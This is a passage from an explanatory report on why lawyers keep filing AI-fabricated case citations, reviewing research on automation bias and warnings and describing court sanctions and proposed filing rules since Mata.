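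Motivation is probably the bigger obstacle for lawyers. One reason is what Cook and Woods call distancing through differencing, or seeing the people who failed as unlike oneself. It resembles the habit that KC and colleagues think helped the surgeons, since both involve blaming a failure on the person responsible, but the effect may depend on what exactly people blame. A lawyer who decides that Schwartz failed because he never opened the cases has identified a mistake they might also make on a busy day, while one who puts it down to carelessness or ignorance about computers has a reason to stop reading. Coverage that made the *Mata* lawyers look ridiculous would have encouraged the second reaction.

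People also fail to learn from others' failures because they are optimistic about their own risk, and experience can make them more optimistic. Dahlin and colleagues call it "spurious success" when a faulty process turns out well. For example, a train driver who falls asleep and wakes up before the next signal may conclude that driving tired isn't very dangerous. Dahlin and colleagues also describe a study in which Japanese nuclear companies didn't learn from other companies' harmless errors if they had made similar ones themselves.

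Unchecked AI research often appears to succeed. A lawyer who used the best GPT-4o release and checked nothing would get a 20-citation brief with no fake citations almost four times in five, and some of the fakes in the other briefs would go unnoticed. After a few months, the lawyer might well blame *Mata* on bad luck or an old version of ChatGPT. Better models would make the problem worse in this one respect, because lawyers would see even more evidence that checking is unnecessary.

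Organizations also lose motivation over time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that drug companies focused on safety after a recall until other goals, such as profit, took priority again. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes this as a cycle of learning and forgetting in all industries, which is a broad conclusion to draw from drug recalls.

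After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its procedures. But the learning faded as managers worried more about launch delays, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. Kletz blamed this kind of repetition on people moving to other jobs, but at NASA it may have been enough that the same people had other things to worry about. A law firm could go through the same cycle much faster, with everyone checking citations in the week after a colleague is sanctioned but perhaps no longer doing so by the next big deadline.

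Fear of punishment gives people a reason to avoid errors but also a reason to hide them. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that punitive leaders and organizations make people less willing to learn.

People who take a warning seriously may still be unable to act on it. Dahlin and colleagues say that surgical checklists, which put lessons from other hospitals into a form that a team can use, have either reduced failures or had no effect. When researchers examined cases where the checklists had no effect, they found that some hospitals hadn't implemented them properly and that some surgeons had resisted them. Even a precise warning from a peer can go unheeded. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France hadn't made them.

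Large organizations aren't always better able to learn from failure. Dahlin and colleagues cite a study in which smaller hospitals did more than larger ones to learn from serious errors and near misses. A solo lawyer has nobody to share the work with, but can change the firm's routine in an afternoon without persuading anyone.

### Why might lawyers learn less?

Nobody appears to have studied whether lawyers learn from one another's AI errors, so any comparison with surgeons and rocket engineers is inference. The comparison also starts from an uncertain premise, because we can't tell from Charlotin's list whether lawyers' error rate fell. KC and colleagues could detect an improvement among surgeons only because they knew how many operations each had performed, and the list has no comparable total.

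With that caution, the conditions do look worse for lawyers in several ways.

| | Heart surgeons | Launch operators | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the failure | A colleague at the same hospital | Best evidence is for their own launches | Usually a stranger in another city |
| Detail about the cause | They can ask the colleague | Often a long technical investigation | A news story or a sanctions order |
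| Visible outcome | The patient survives or dies | The rocket reaches orbit or doesn't | A fake may never be noticed |
| Repeated practice | About 92 operations each, on average | Many launches of similar rockets | Many briefs, but little feedback on citations |
| Who can change the procedure | The surgeon and the hospital | The operator's managers | The firm's management, or the lawyer alone |

The most important difference is probably that a surgeon's outcomes are visible. A surgeon learns within days or weeks whether the patient survived, and so can everyone else in the department. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief may win the motion and then have no reason to suspect that one of the cases was invented. A lawyer could file a hundred briefs and learn nothing about citations, because repetition helps only if people can tell which attempts went wrong.

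Organizations can get fast feedback and still fail to act on it. NASA knew that the shuttle Atlantis had lost a piece of insulation during a launch in 2002, but did little about it because the mission succeeded. It took the problem seriously only after lost insulation destroyed Columbia a few months later, when investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai says organizations should analyze small failures and near misses rather than wait for a major failure (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

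Castel's opinion in *Mata* is public and explains who searched for what and when. A lawyer who read it could learn more about that failure than most surgeons know about a death at another hospital. But few lawyers have a professional reason to read a sanctions order closely unless they are facing one themselves.

Having someone responsible for changing the procedure may matter as much as any of this. Large law firms have such people, but those at Butler Snow and Gordon Rees left it to each lawyer to follow the policy. The railroads had outside agencies that kept recommending changes and regulators that could require them.

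Medicine is an imperfect model for law because medical errors can be harder to recognize. Dahlin and colleagues say that the risk of train accidents fell by 70% over 25 years, while deaths from hospital errors showed little or no improvement. They think one reason is that very sick patients often die even when nobody makes a mistake, which makes it hard to tell an error from bad luck. In law, anyone who looks up a cited case and finds that it doesn't exist knows that something went wrong.

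Closeness is probably the easiest factor for researchers to test. For each sanction, they could check a random sample of briefs from before and after it for fabricated citations, comparing three groups: the sanctioned lawyer's colleagues, other lawyers who practice in the same court, and lawyers who work far away. If lawyers learn the way the surgeons in KC and colleagues' study seem to, the share of briefs with fabricated citations should fall among the sanctioned lawyer's colleagues and hardly change among lawyers who only read about the case.

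## Does knowing that AI makes things up lead people to check it?

Knowing that AI makes things up leads some people to check some of its output. In experiments, general warnings have had little or no effect on what people do. Specific warnings and learning that one has just been misled seem to work better. Even doctors who had taken a course on judging AI output did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. None of these experiments involved lawyers, and few recorded whether anyone opened a source.

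Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can lead people to act on bad output, as when a lawyer files a fabricated citation, or to fail to act, as when a lawyer misses a fabricated citation because citation-checking software didn't flag it.

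*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies of AI advice often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. People can do any one of these without the others. By his second account, Schwartz doubted *Varghese* when he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, but he didn't check it. Latham's reviewers checked their article and still missed the wrong title. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. So most of the research measures whether people followed bad advice without measuring whether they tried to check it.

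### A lesson on hallucinations

In June 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues gave a 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations during a summer course for high-school students. *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response* reports on the 19 students who agreed to take part in the study. Before the course, all 19 agreed that language models can produce false information, 14 of them strongly.

The students did two short tasks before the lesson and similar ones after it. They had a chatbot available but could use any other tool. One task asked about events too recent for the chatbot's training data, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The other asked for ten links supporting one side of a debate. Li and colleagues based this task partly on news of a lawyer who had cited nonexistent cases.

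| | Before the lesson | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could describe how a model comes to invent sources | 3 | 18 |
| Accepted a chatbot's answer on current events without checking | 9 | 1 |
| Submitted at least one nonexistent source | 7 | 4 |

Almost all the students learned why models invent sources, but the links they submitted improved much less. Three students submitted nonexistent sources both times, four did so only the first time, and one did so only the second time. The improvement could easily be due to chance, because a split at least this uneven would happen 37.5% of the time if each of the five students who changed had been equally likely to change in either direction.

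Three of the four students who still submitted nonexistent sources had been careful with the current-events questions on the same day, so they knew how to check and weren't careless in general. Li and colleagues think effort explains part of the difference, because searching for a fact is about as easy as asking a chatbot, while opening ten links is tedious.

Feedback probably mattered too. The teachers went over the answers to the first current-events task, so students who had trusted the chatbot found out they were wrong. Four said this was why they switched to an internet search. One wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me". Nobody told the students whether their links worked, and most lawyers who file an unchecked brief don't get that kind of feedback either.

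The study had no control group, so even the improvement on current events may not have come from the lesson. Students who got the same feedback without the lesson might have improved as much. The second round also had only two current-events questions instead of four, and it came right after the lesson, when students were still thinking about hallucinations.

Before the lesson, students checked the chatbot's answer to a current-events question 3 times out of 16 when it was a plain answer, and 6 times out of 10 when the chatbot mentioned its limits or suggested looking elsewhere. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a doubt raised about a particular answer may prompt more checking than knowing in general that AI makes things up, and a fabricated case citation usually comes with no such hint.

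### General warnings and specific ones

Chatbot companies have put general warnings under their products for years. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a warning on 419 American adults recruited online. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half the participants saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information.

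The warning lowered people's ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering their ratings of the true ones, as a good warning should, but the effect was small. Whether an answer was true or false accounted for 59% of the relevant variation in ratings, and the warning's effect on the difference between true and false answers accounted for 1%. Nahar and colleagues also measured people's opinions of the answers, not whether they checked them. A person who lowers a rating from 4 to 3 might still use the answer. Asking people to rate accuracy also reminds them to think about it, and lawyers don't get that reminder at work.

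In a later trial, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. They then read a message, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

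The title makes the result sound worse than it was. The students mostly ignored ChatGPT with or without the warning, so there was little misplaced trust to remove. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, switching also wasn't clearly a mistake. And the trial was too small to rule out that the warning roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

Willison hoped in 2023 that the *Mata* story would "inoculate" professionals. Psychologists use the same word for warning people about misinformation before they encounter it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning, meant to lower trust in AI as a source. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people did trust AI less in general, but a particular piece of false AI content influenced their reasoning as much as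 before. A lawyer who knows about *Mata* could likewise become more suspicious of chatbots and still accept an invented case that looks right.

Warnings can also make people reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI help with estimating numbers and solving logic problems from the law school admission test, and tried three ways of making them more careful, including a permanent disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues report that each method reduced excessive reliance in at least some versions of the task, but that people generally didn't become better at judging when to rely on the AI.

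The most encouraging evidence comes from warnings about specific weaknesses. At Boston University, Chi Vu and colleagues told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of work. Scientific American reports that the students warned about source summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning had no significant effect on whether students checked the mathematics, and few did.

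Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said they checked less because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Vu told the magazine that the message "wasn't ignored exactly" but that competing pressures and trust in AI on certain tasks outweighed it. The article doesn't give the number of students or the size of the effect, so it's hard to say how much better the specific warning worked.

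This fits an earlier result by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Blanchard and colleagues describe. People caught more AI errors in three areas when they had a description of where the system tended to fail. By that standard, the *Mata* coverage gave lawyers what should be a good warning, that ChatGPT invents case citations. The warning may have been too specific for Johnson in Alabama, who distrusted ChatGPT but trusted a Word plug-in that ran on it.

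### Feedback and cash rewards

Four of Li's students changed their method after learning that the chatbot had misled them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on a larger scale and combined it with financial incentives. Its three experiments involved a total of 1,372 people.

Participants answered seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

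In the first experiment, which tested 359 people in a laboratory, those without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were false.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They consider it broader than automation bias. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. But those were the wrong answers that people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. Some people who followed the assistant would therefore have made the same mistakes without it, so the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of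 the harm.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the time limit solved fewer puzzles, but there was no reliable sign that they were less selective about the assistant's advice. They followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit. This is some evidence that deadlines aren't to blame for misplaced trust, although a 30-second limit on a puzzle isn't much like a deadline for a legal brief.

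In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. About half of them got 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right away whether each answer was correct.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the assistant's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
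| Solved the puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The cash rewards and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. People still followed wrong answers more than half the time, even though many had presumably seen the assistant fail a few minutes earlier. Everyone in this group got both the rewards and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

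People in this group also did much better without the assistant, so part of the improvement came from trying harder at everything. They did 18.7 percentage points worse with an assistant that was wrong than when working alone, while the others did 11.7 points worse. These differences are rough because each person had only one puzzle without the assistant, but they don't suggest that bad advice harmed this group less.

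How far this applies to lawyers depends on how they can check the AI's answers. A person who expects to solve 42% of the puzzles alone can sensibly copy an assistant that is right half the time. But a lawyer who doubts a citation doesn't have to choose between their own guess and the AI's, because they can look in a database to see whether the case exists.

### Trained doctors

The closest evidence on practicing professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

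Doctors offered sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group's recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the bad advice.

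This is strong evidence that a long course doesn't make doctors immune, but it doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. Judging legal training by whether a sanctioned lawyer attended it has the same problem.

Most professionals would probably say that they check. In a survey in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but the students reported less progress in judging its accuracy. One had accepted a wrong answer about tax law and concluded that spotting such errors requires knowing the field. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that most verify responses at least some of the time. That description would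 also fit Li's students, some of whom checked their facts but still submitted dead links.

Some people may also think the answer has already been checked. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a chatbot's high confidence to mean that it had "double-checked", so they wouldn't need to. A lawyer could easily assume the same about a product that advertises linked legal citations.

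### Why checking fades

Checking a good tool's output takes time and usually turns up no errors, so people see less need for each further check. This effect should be stronger with better tools.

The table below shows how what checking is like changes as fabricated citations become rarer. The lookup times are based on one lawyer's statement to a court that typing a citation into a database takes 7.6 seconds. The reading times assume five minutes per case, which is optimistic.

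| Share of citations that are fake | Chance that the first 50 checks find nothing | Lookup time per fake found | Reading time per fake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Less than 1 in a million | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 2.5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 13 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 83 hours 20 minutes |

A lawyer who checked anything from a tool like those of 2023, at the top of the table, would soon have learned not to trust it. If one citation in 1,000 were fake, most lawyers could check 50, find no fakes, and conclude that checking is pointless. Looking up whether a case exists would still take little time compared with the trouble it prevents. Reading every case just to catch AI errors would take a great deal of time, although lawyers have other reasons to read the cases they cite.

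A more accurate tool can even lead to more fake citations in filed briefs if lawyers check its output less. Suppose a tool invents one citation in 20 and a lawyer checks 95% of all citations. Then one citation in 400 is a fake that gets through (1/20 × 1/20). If a new tool invents only one in 100 but the lawyer checks only half, one citation in 200 is a fake that gets through, twice the earlier rate.

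This can't continue forever. Once the tool invents fewer than one citation in 400, the lawyer files fewer fakes than at the start, even without checking anything. A lawyer who never checked benefits from every improvement. Charlotin mostly attributes the recent decline in his list to better tools. If the decline is real, it suggests that errors may now be falling faster than checking is.

People who stop checking AI output no longer find the errors that would make them start again. The psychologist Sophie Nightingale told Scientific American, "They don't ever get to the ground truth."

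The argument is convincing, but the AI experiments described here support it only indirectly. The closest is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

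These very large effects occurred among people doing their own kind of work, after a run of good advice. But all the radiologists saw that run, so without a comparison group that saw an error early on, the study can't show that the run made them less careful. Some of the drop could also reflect how hard the mammograms were. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments provide even less evidence about whether caution fades, because the assistant was wrong about half the time from the beginning.

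How hard errors are to check for seems to matter, as well as how rare they are. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to AI output when it's harder to confirm independently. Better models could also worsen this problem if their remaining errors are mostly real court cases cited for the wrong point, since those take minutes to find, rather than the seconds it takes to find an invented case.

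Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same long task with AI tools that differ only in how often they make mistakes, then counting the sources people open each week. A law firm could run a similar test by putting a few fake citations into practice drafts and seeing who finds them.

### From volunteers to lawyers

Most participants in these studies were students or paid volunteers, and none could lose a license over a wrong answer. A lawyer has far more at stake than 20 cents, which should lead to more checking. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that even small rewards with feedback have some effect. But a lawyer's penalty comes months later, if at all, while Shaw and Nave's participants learned the result immediately.

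People can take a task seriously and still defer to a machine. In experiments that Scientific American describes, participants sorted images into civilians and enemy fighters in a simulated drone war, after seeing pictures of what a strike does. A robot then disagreed with some of their choices at random. They changed their answers in most of those cases, although their first answers had mostly been right. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, said that "these people were really trying", but the participants knew that nobody would die.

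The experiments differ from legal work in more than their stakes. They lasted minutes or hours, and the warnings came just before the task, whereas a lawyer may have read about *Mata* three years ago. Researchers also have to include many errors to get measurable results in a short session, so they can't easily reproduce the boredom of checking a tool that is nearly always right. Both differences suggest that warnings would have less effect in practice than in a laboratory. But checking is easier for a lawyer than it was in most of the experiments, because a lawyer usually knows the subject, has a database open and can confirm without special skill that a case exists.

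Field studies could settle some of this, but Blanchard and colleagues label only one of the 18 studies in their table a field experiment, and it tested management consultants. They also note that even experts may struggle to tell which tasks an AI system does badly.

Court records have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They show real, licensed lawyers, some of whom, like Kathryn Williams in the Mississippi fee dispute, plainly knew about the danger. But they leave out the lawyers who knew about it and checked.

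## Have fines, bar referrals and court rules reduced the filings?

Nobody has measured whether penalties or court rules have reduced the number of fabricated citations in court filings. The largest well-documented penalty has grown from $5,000 in *Mata* to about $110,000, and some judges now suspend lawyers or end their clients' cases. Judges see only the people whom the penalties didn't deter, and can't tell how many others started checking their citations. Many judges and commentators still conclude from the continuing filings that lighter penalties failed, and they may be right.

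### From $5,000 to $110,000

Fines stayed small for the first two and a half years. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) covers 50 federal decisions about lawyers who had cited AI fabrications. Courts imposed sanctions in more than 40 of them, most often a fine of $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal fees cost lawyers much more, up to $85,567.75 for one who had misused AI in four related Florida cases.

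An Indiana case shows how judges began to justify larger fines. In *Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, HoosierVac's lawyer, Rafael Ramirez, cited a nonexistent case in each of three briefs. Other courts had fined lawyers $2,000 to $5,000 for similar conduct. Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana wrote in his February 2025 *Report and Recommendation* that those penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent" and recommended a fine of $15,000, or $5,000 per brief.

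As evidence, Dinsmore cited Ramirez's statement that he hadn't known AI could invent cases. But a bigger fine can deter a lawyer who has never heard of the problem only if it gets more coverage and the news reaches him. Ramirez also told Dinsmore that he had since taken courses on AI and was using products he had been assured would not hallucinate. His reliance on that assurance is worrying. In May the district judge repeated the point about deterrence but cut the amount to $6,000, partly because of the courses and the damage to Ramirez's reputation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Order on Report and Recommendation*.

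The $110,000 penalty came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon winery dispute with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. Joanne Couvrette's lawyer, Stephen Brigandi of California, was working for free. The other side pointed out two fake cases on April 4, 2025, and four weeks later Brigandi filed his next brief, which cited six more. When the other side prepared a motion for sanctions, he filed amended briefs that dropped the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

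Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) itemizes the total from Clarke's two orders:

| Part of the penalty | Who owes it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nonexistent cases at $500 each | Brigandi | $7,500.00 |
| 8 fabricated quotations at $1,000 each | Brigandi | $8,000.00 |
| 85% of the other side's legal fees | Brigandi | $80,498.72 |
| 15% of the other side's legal fees | Timothy Murphy, local counsel | $14,205.66 |
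| Total | | $110,204.38 |

NWSidebar reports the same $15,500 fine, and the rounded figures in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* match the other amounts. So most of the money is compensation for the other side's lawyers, and only about a seventh is a fine.

Clarke took the fines of $500 and $1,000 from the Oregon Court of Appeals, which had introduced them nine days earlier. He added the fees because he thought fixed fines might not be enough. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and one might decide that handing research to a chatbot was worth $500 per fake case. He also permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims. Unrebutted evidence indicated that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself; otherwise, dismissal would have been a harsh punishment for her lawyer's mistake.

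Clarke penalized Murphy, who hadn't signed the briefs, for exercising no oversight as local counsel, but added that local counsel don't ordinarily have to check the visiting lawyer's citations. A local lawyer could therefore meet Clarke's standard without catching any fake cases.

Penalties can go unpaid after a court imposes them. By June 12, 2026, Brigandi hadn't paid the $15,500, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he shouldn't be held in contempt. In July Brigandi asked the court to drop the sanctions, saying he had never used AI.

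### Suspensions, dismissals and some small fines

Courts have also imposed penalties that were not only financial. The Alabama case *Rivera v. Triad Properties* ended in March 2026 with a three-month suspension from one federal district and more than $47,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). On the same day, another Alabama judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practice. In June, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practicing before it for six months, mainly for repeatedly hiding what had happened.

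Suspensions date back to at least November 2023, when Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill, five months after *Mata*. He had blamed an intern for his fake citations and admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT. His suspension was for a year and a day, but he had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation.

The Sixth Circuit appeals court may have imposed an even larger penalty than Clarke's, but published accounts of *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) differ on the amount. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports a $15,000 punitive sanction for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's fees. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the punitive sanction at $45,000. The lawyers had challenged the court's authority to ask how they prepared the briefs.

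Several judges, including Clarke and Katherine Polk Failla, have ended cases. Failla entered the default judgment in the New York dispute over stolen toys. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept answering requests to correct his filings with more fake citations, according to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026). In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition. It had given the petitioners a chance to fix their paperwork, and less than 12 hours later they filed a declaration citing at least four more cases that don't exist, according to Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*.

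But many penalties are still about as small as in 2023. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit appeals court only admonished a lawyer for citing two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). The lawyer had denied using AI, then admitted in a letter that the cases came from another brief, which couldn't be located. In May an Indiana judge, citing recent Seventh Circuit guidance, imposed a $2,000 sanction instead of the recommended $7,500, according to Konnath's *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (2026). In June the Seventh Circuit fined a lawyer $5,000, the same amount as in *Mata*, for a brief in which about half the cases were nonexistent or wrongly labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. He told the court that another lawyer had used the AI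 and admitted that he hadn't reviewed the brief before filing it, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026).

Rudy Renfer, the former federal prosecutor, received only a public reprimand. The judge in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* wrote that Renfer's conduct would normally justify serious sanctions but took into account the professional consequences he had already suffered.

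Lawyers therefore can't easily predict the penalty, which has ranged from a warning to a six-figure bill. Part of the spread reflects how many fakes there were, and much of it reflects what the lawyer did afterward. Much of the escalation is thus a response to cover-ups and repeat filings more than to a first unchecked brief.

The standard for sanctions also varies by region. Most federal appeals courts ask whether the lawyer acted reasonably, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith when a judge raises the issue without a motion from the other side, as judges usually do. In 2024 a New York judge found that a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had been extremely careless in citing three fake cases, but couldn't sanction him because he had honestly believed that another lawyer found them.

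The opposing side can also have difficulty recovering its legal fees. Under Rule 11, a judge can award them only if that side files a motion, after first giving the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. The fund suing HoosierVac asked for its costs at the hearing rather than by motion, so Dinsmore had to refuse. Rodriguez proposes removing both requirements for AI hallucinations and applying the reasonableness test everywhere.

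### The Fifth Circuit decides against a rule

The appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule to prevent fabricated citations. After *Mata*, a committee of three judges proposed that everyone filing a document, with or without a lawyer, certify either that they had not used generative AI to prepare it or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy.

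The court received 13 comments from judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Many considered the rule unnecessary because existing rules already require accurate filings. In 2024 the court agreed, dropped the proposal, and posted a reminder on its website that lawyers must check what they file. (The exact sequence is unclear, because Elrod dates the committee's appointment to spring 2024 but cites a notice of its proposal from January 4 of that year.)

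In February 2026, addressing the reply brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, Elrod wrote that fabricated citations were "a problem that is getting worse—not better" despite news stories, courses and warnings from judges. Her evidence was Charlotin's list, which then had 239 American cases involving lawyers. The count shows that more courts were dealing with the problem, but not that a larger share of AI-assisted briefs contained fabricated citations.

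The brief came from Heather Hersh, who was defending a colleague at her firm against sanctions for suing without a proper investigation. Several of its 16 fabricated quotations were about when courts may sanction lawyers. The court also listed five other serious misstatements, including a claim that an earlier appeals decision had reversed a sanction that it actually upheld.

Asked to explain, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and didn't mention AI. The court didn't believe her and sent five more questions. She then named six sources. One was Google Scholar, which has no case summaries that could have misled her. The court searched the summaries on three others, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, and found none of the false quotations. The last two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. When the court asked directly whether she had used AI,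 she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She never described checking her facts, so the court concluded that she hadn't. It also thought she had probably used AI to write her first response.

The court fined Hersh $2,500, half the amount in *Mata*, and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been honest. In June 2025, about three months before she filed the *Fletcher* brief, a judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly and warned her that monetary sanctions were likely next time. Elrod doesn't connect that earlier case to AI.

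The rejected rule might have reminded Hersh to check before she had anything to hide. But she gave misleading answers to direct questions from an appeals court, so she could easily have signed a false certificate. Elrod didn't reopen the question of a rule and wrote that existing ones are "well equipped to handle these types of cases". Elrod was able to punish Hersh under those rules, but her remark that the problem is getting worse suggests she doubts that they prevent such briefs.

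### Rules for people who file

Other courts and professional bodies adopted rules or advice. Yeary (2026) describes courts moving from punishing bad filings to requiring disclosure and verification from the start.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges' standing orders | Varies from a general caution to disclosure, certification or a ban on AI | Adopted judge by judge since 2023 |
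| American Bar Association (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 | Careful review of AI output used in court | Issued July 29, 2024, as advice |
| Two Florida trial-court circuits | Certifying whether AI helped create a filing | Adopted locally |
| State Bar of California amendment | Verifying that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Still a proposal in October 2026 |
| Texas amendment | Stating that citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated | Still a proposal in October 2026 |

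The two Florida circuits are the state's largest, and one covers Miami-Dade County. Their disclosure requirement even covers summaries of depositions, according to Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. The two proposals come from Demir. California's existing rule, in force since September 2025, requires policies for its courts but not for the people who file in them.

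The ABA's opinion explains how existing ethics rules apply to AI. According to Vaquill's summary, how much a lawyer needs to check depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible for many kinds of legal work, but with citations, a lawyer could still repeat Ramirez's mistake of trusting a product because someone promised it wouldn't hallucinate.

Disclosing AI use can help a judge or opponent decide which briefs to check, so it could raise the chance of catching a fake. It becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI, because a label that appears on nearly every brief doesn't help anyone choose between them. Certification is meant to make the filer stop and check, and it makes it harder to plead ignorance. But every lawyer who signs a brief already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, and many of those caught had signed without reading.

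Some orders also don't cover the main risk, which is using AI for research. In New York, Judge Vernon Broderick requires parties to disclose AI use and to certify that they have verified any text it drafted. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as requiring no certification when someone uses AI only for research. Schwartz was using ChatGPT for research when it gave him *Varghese*.

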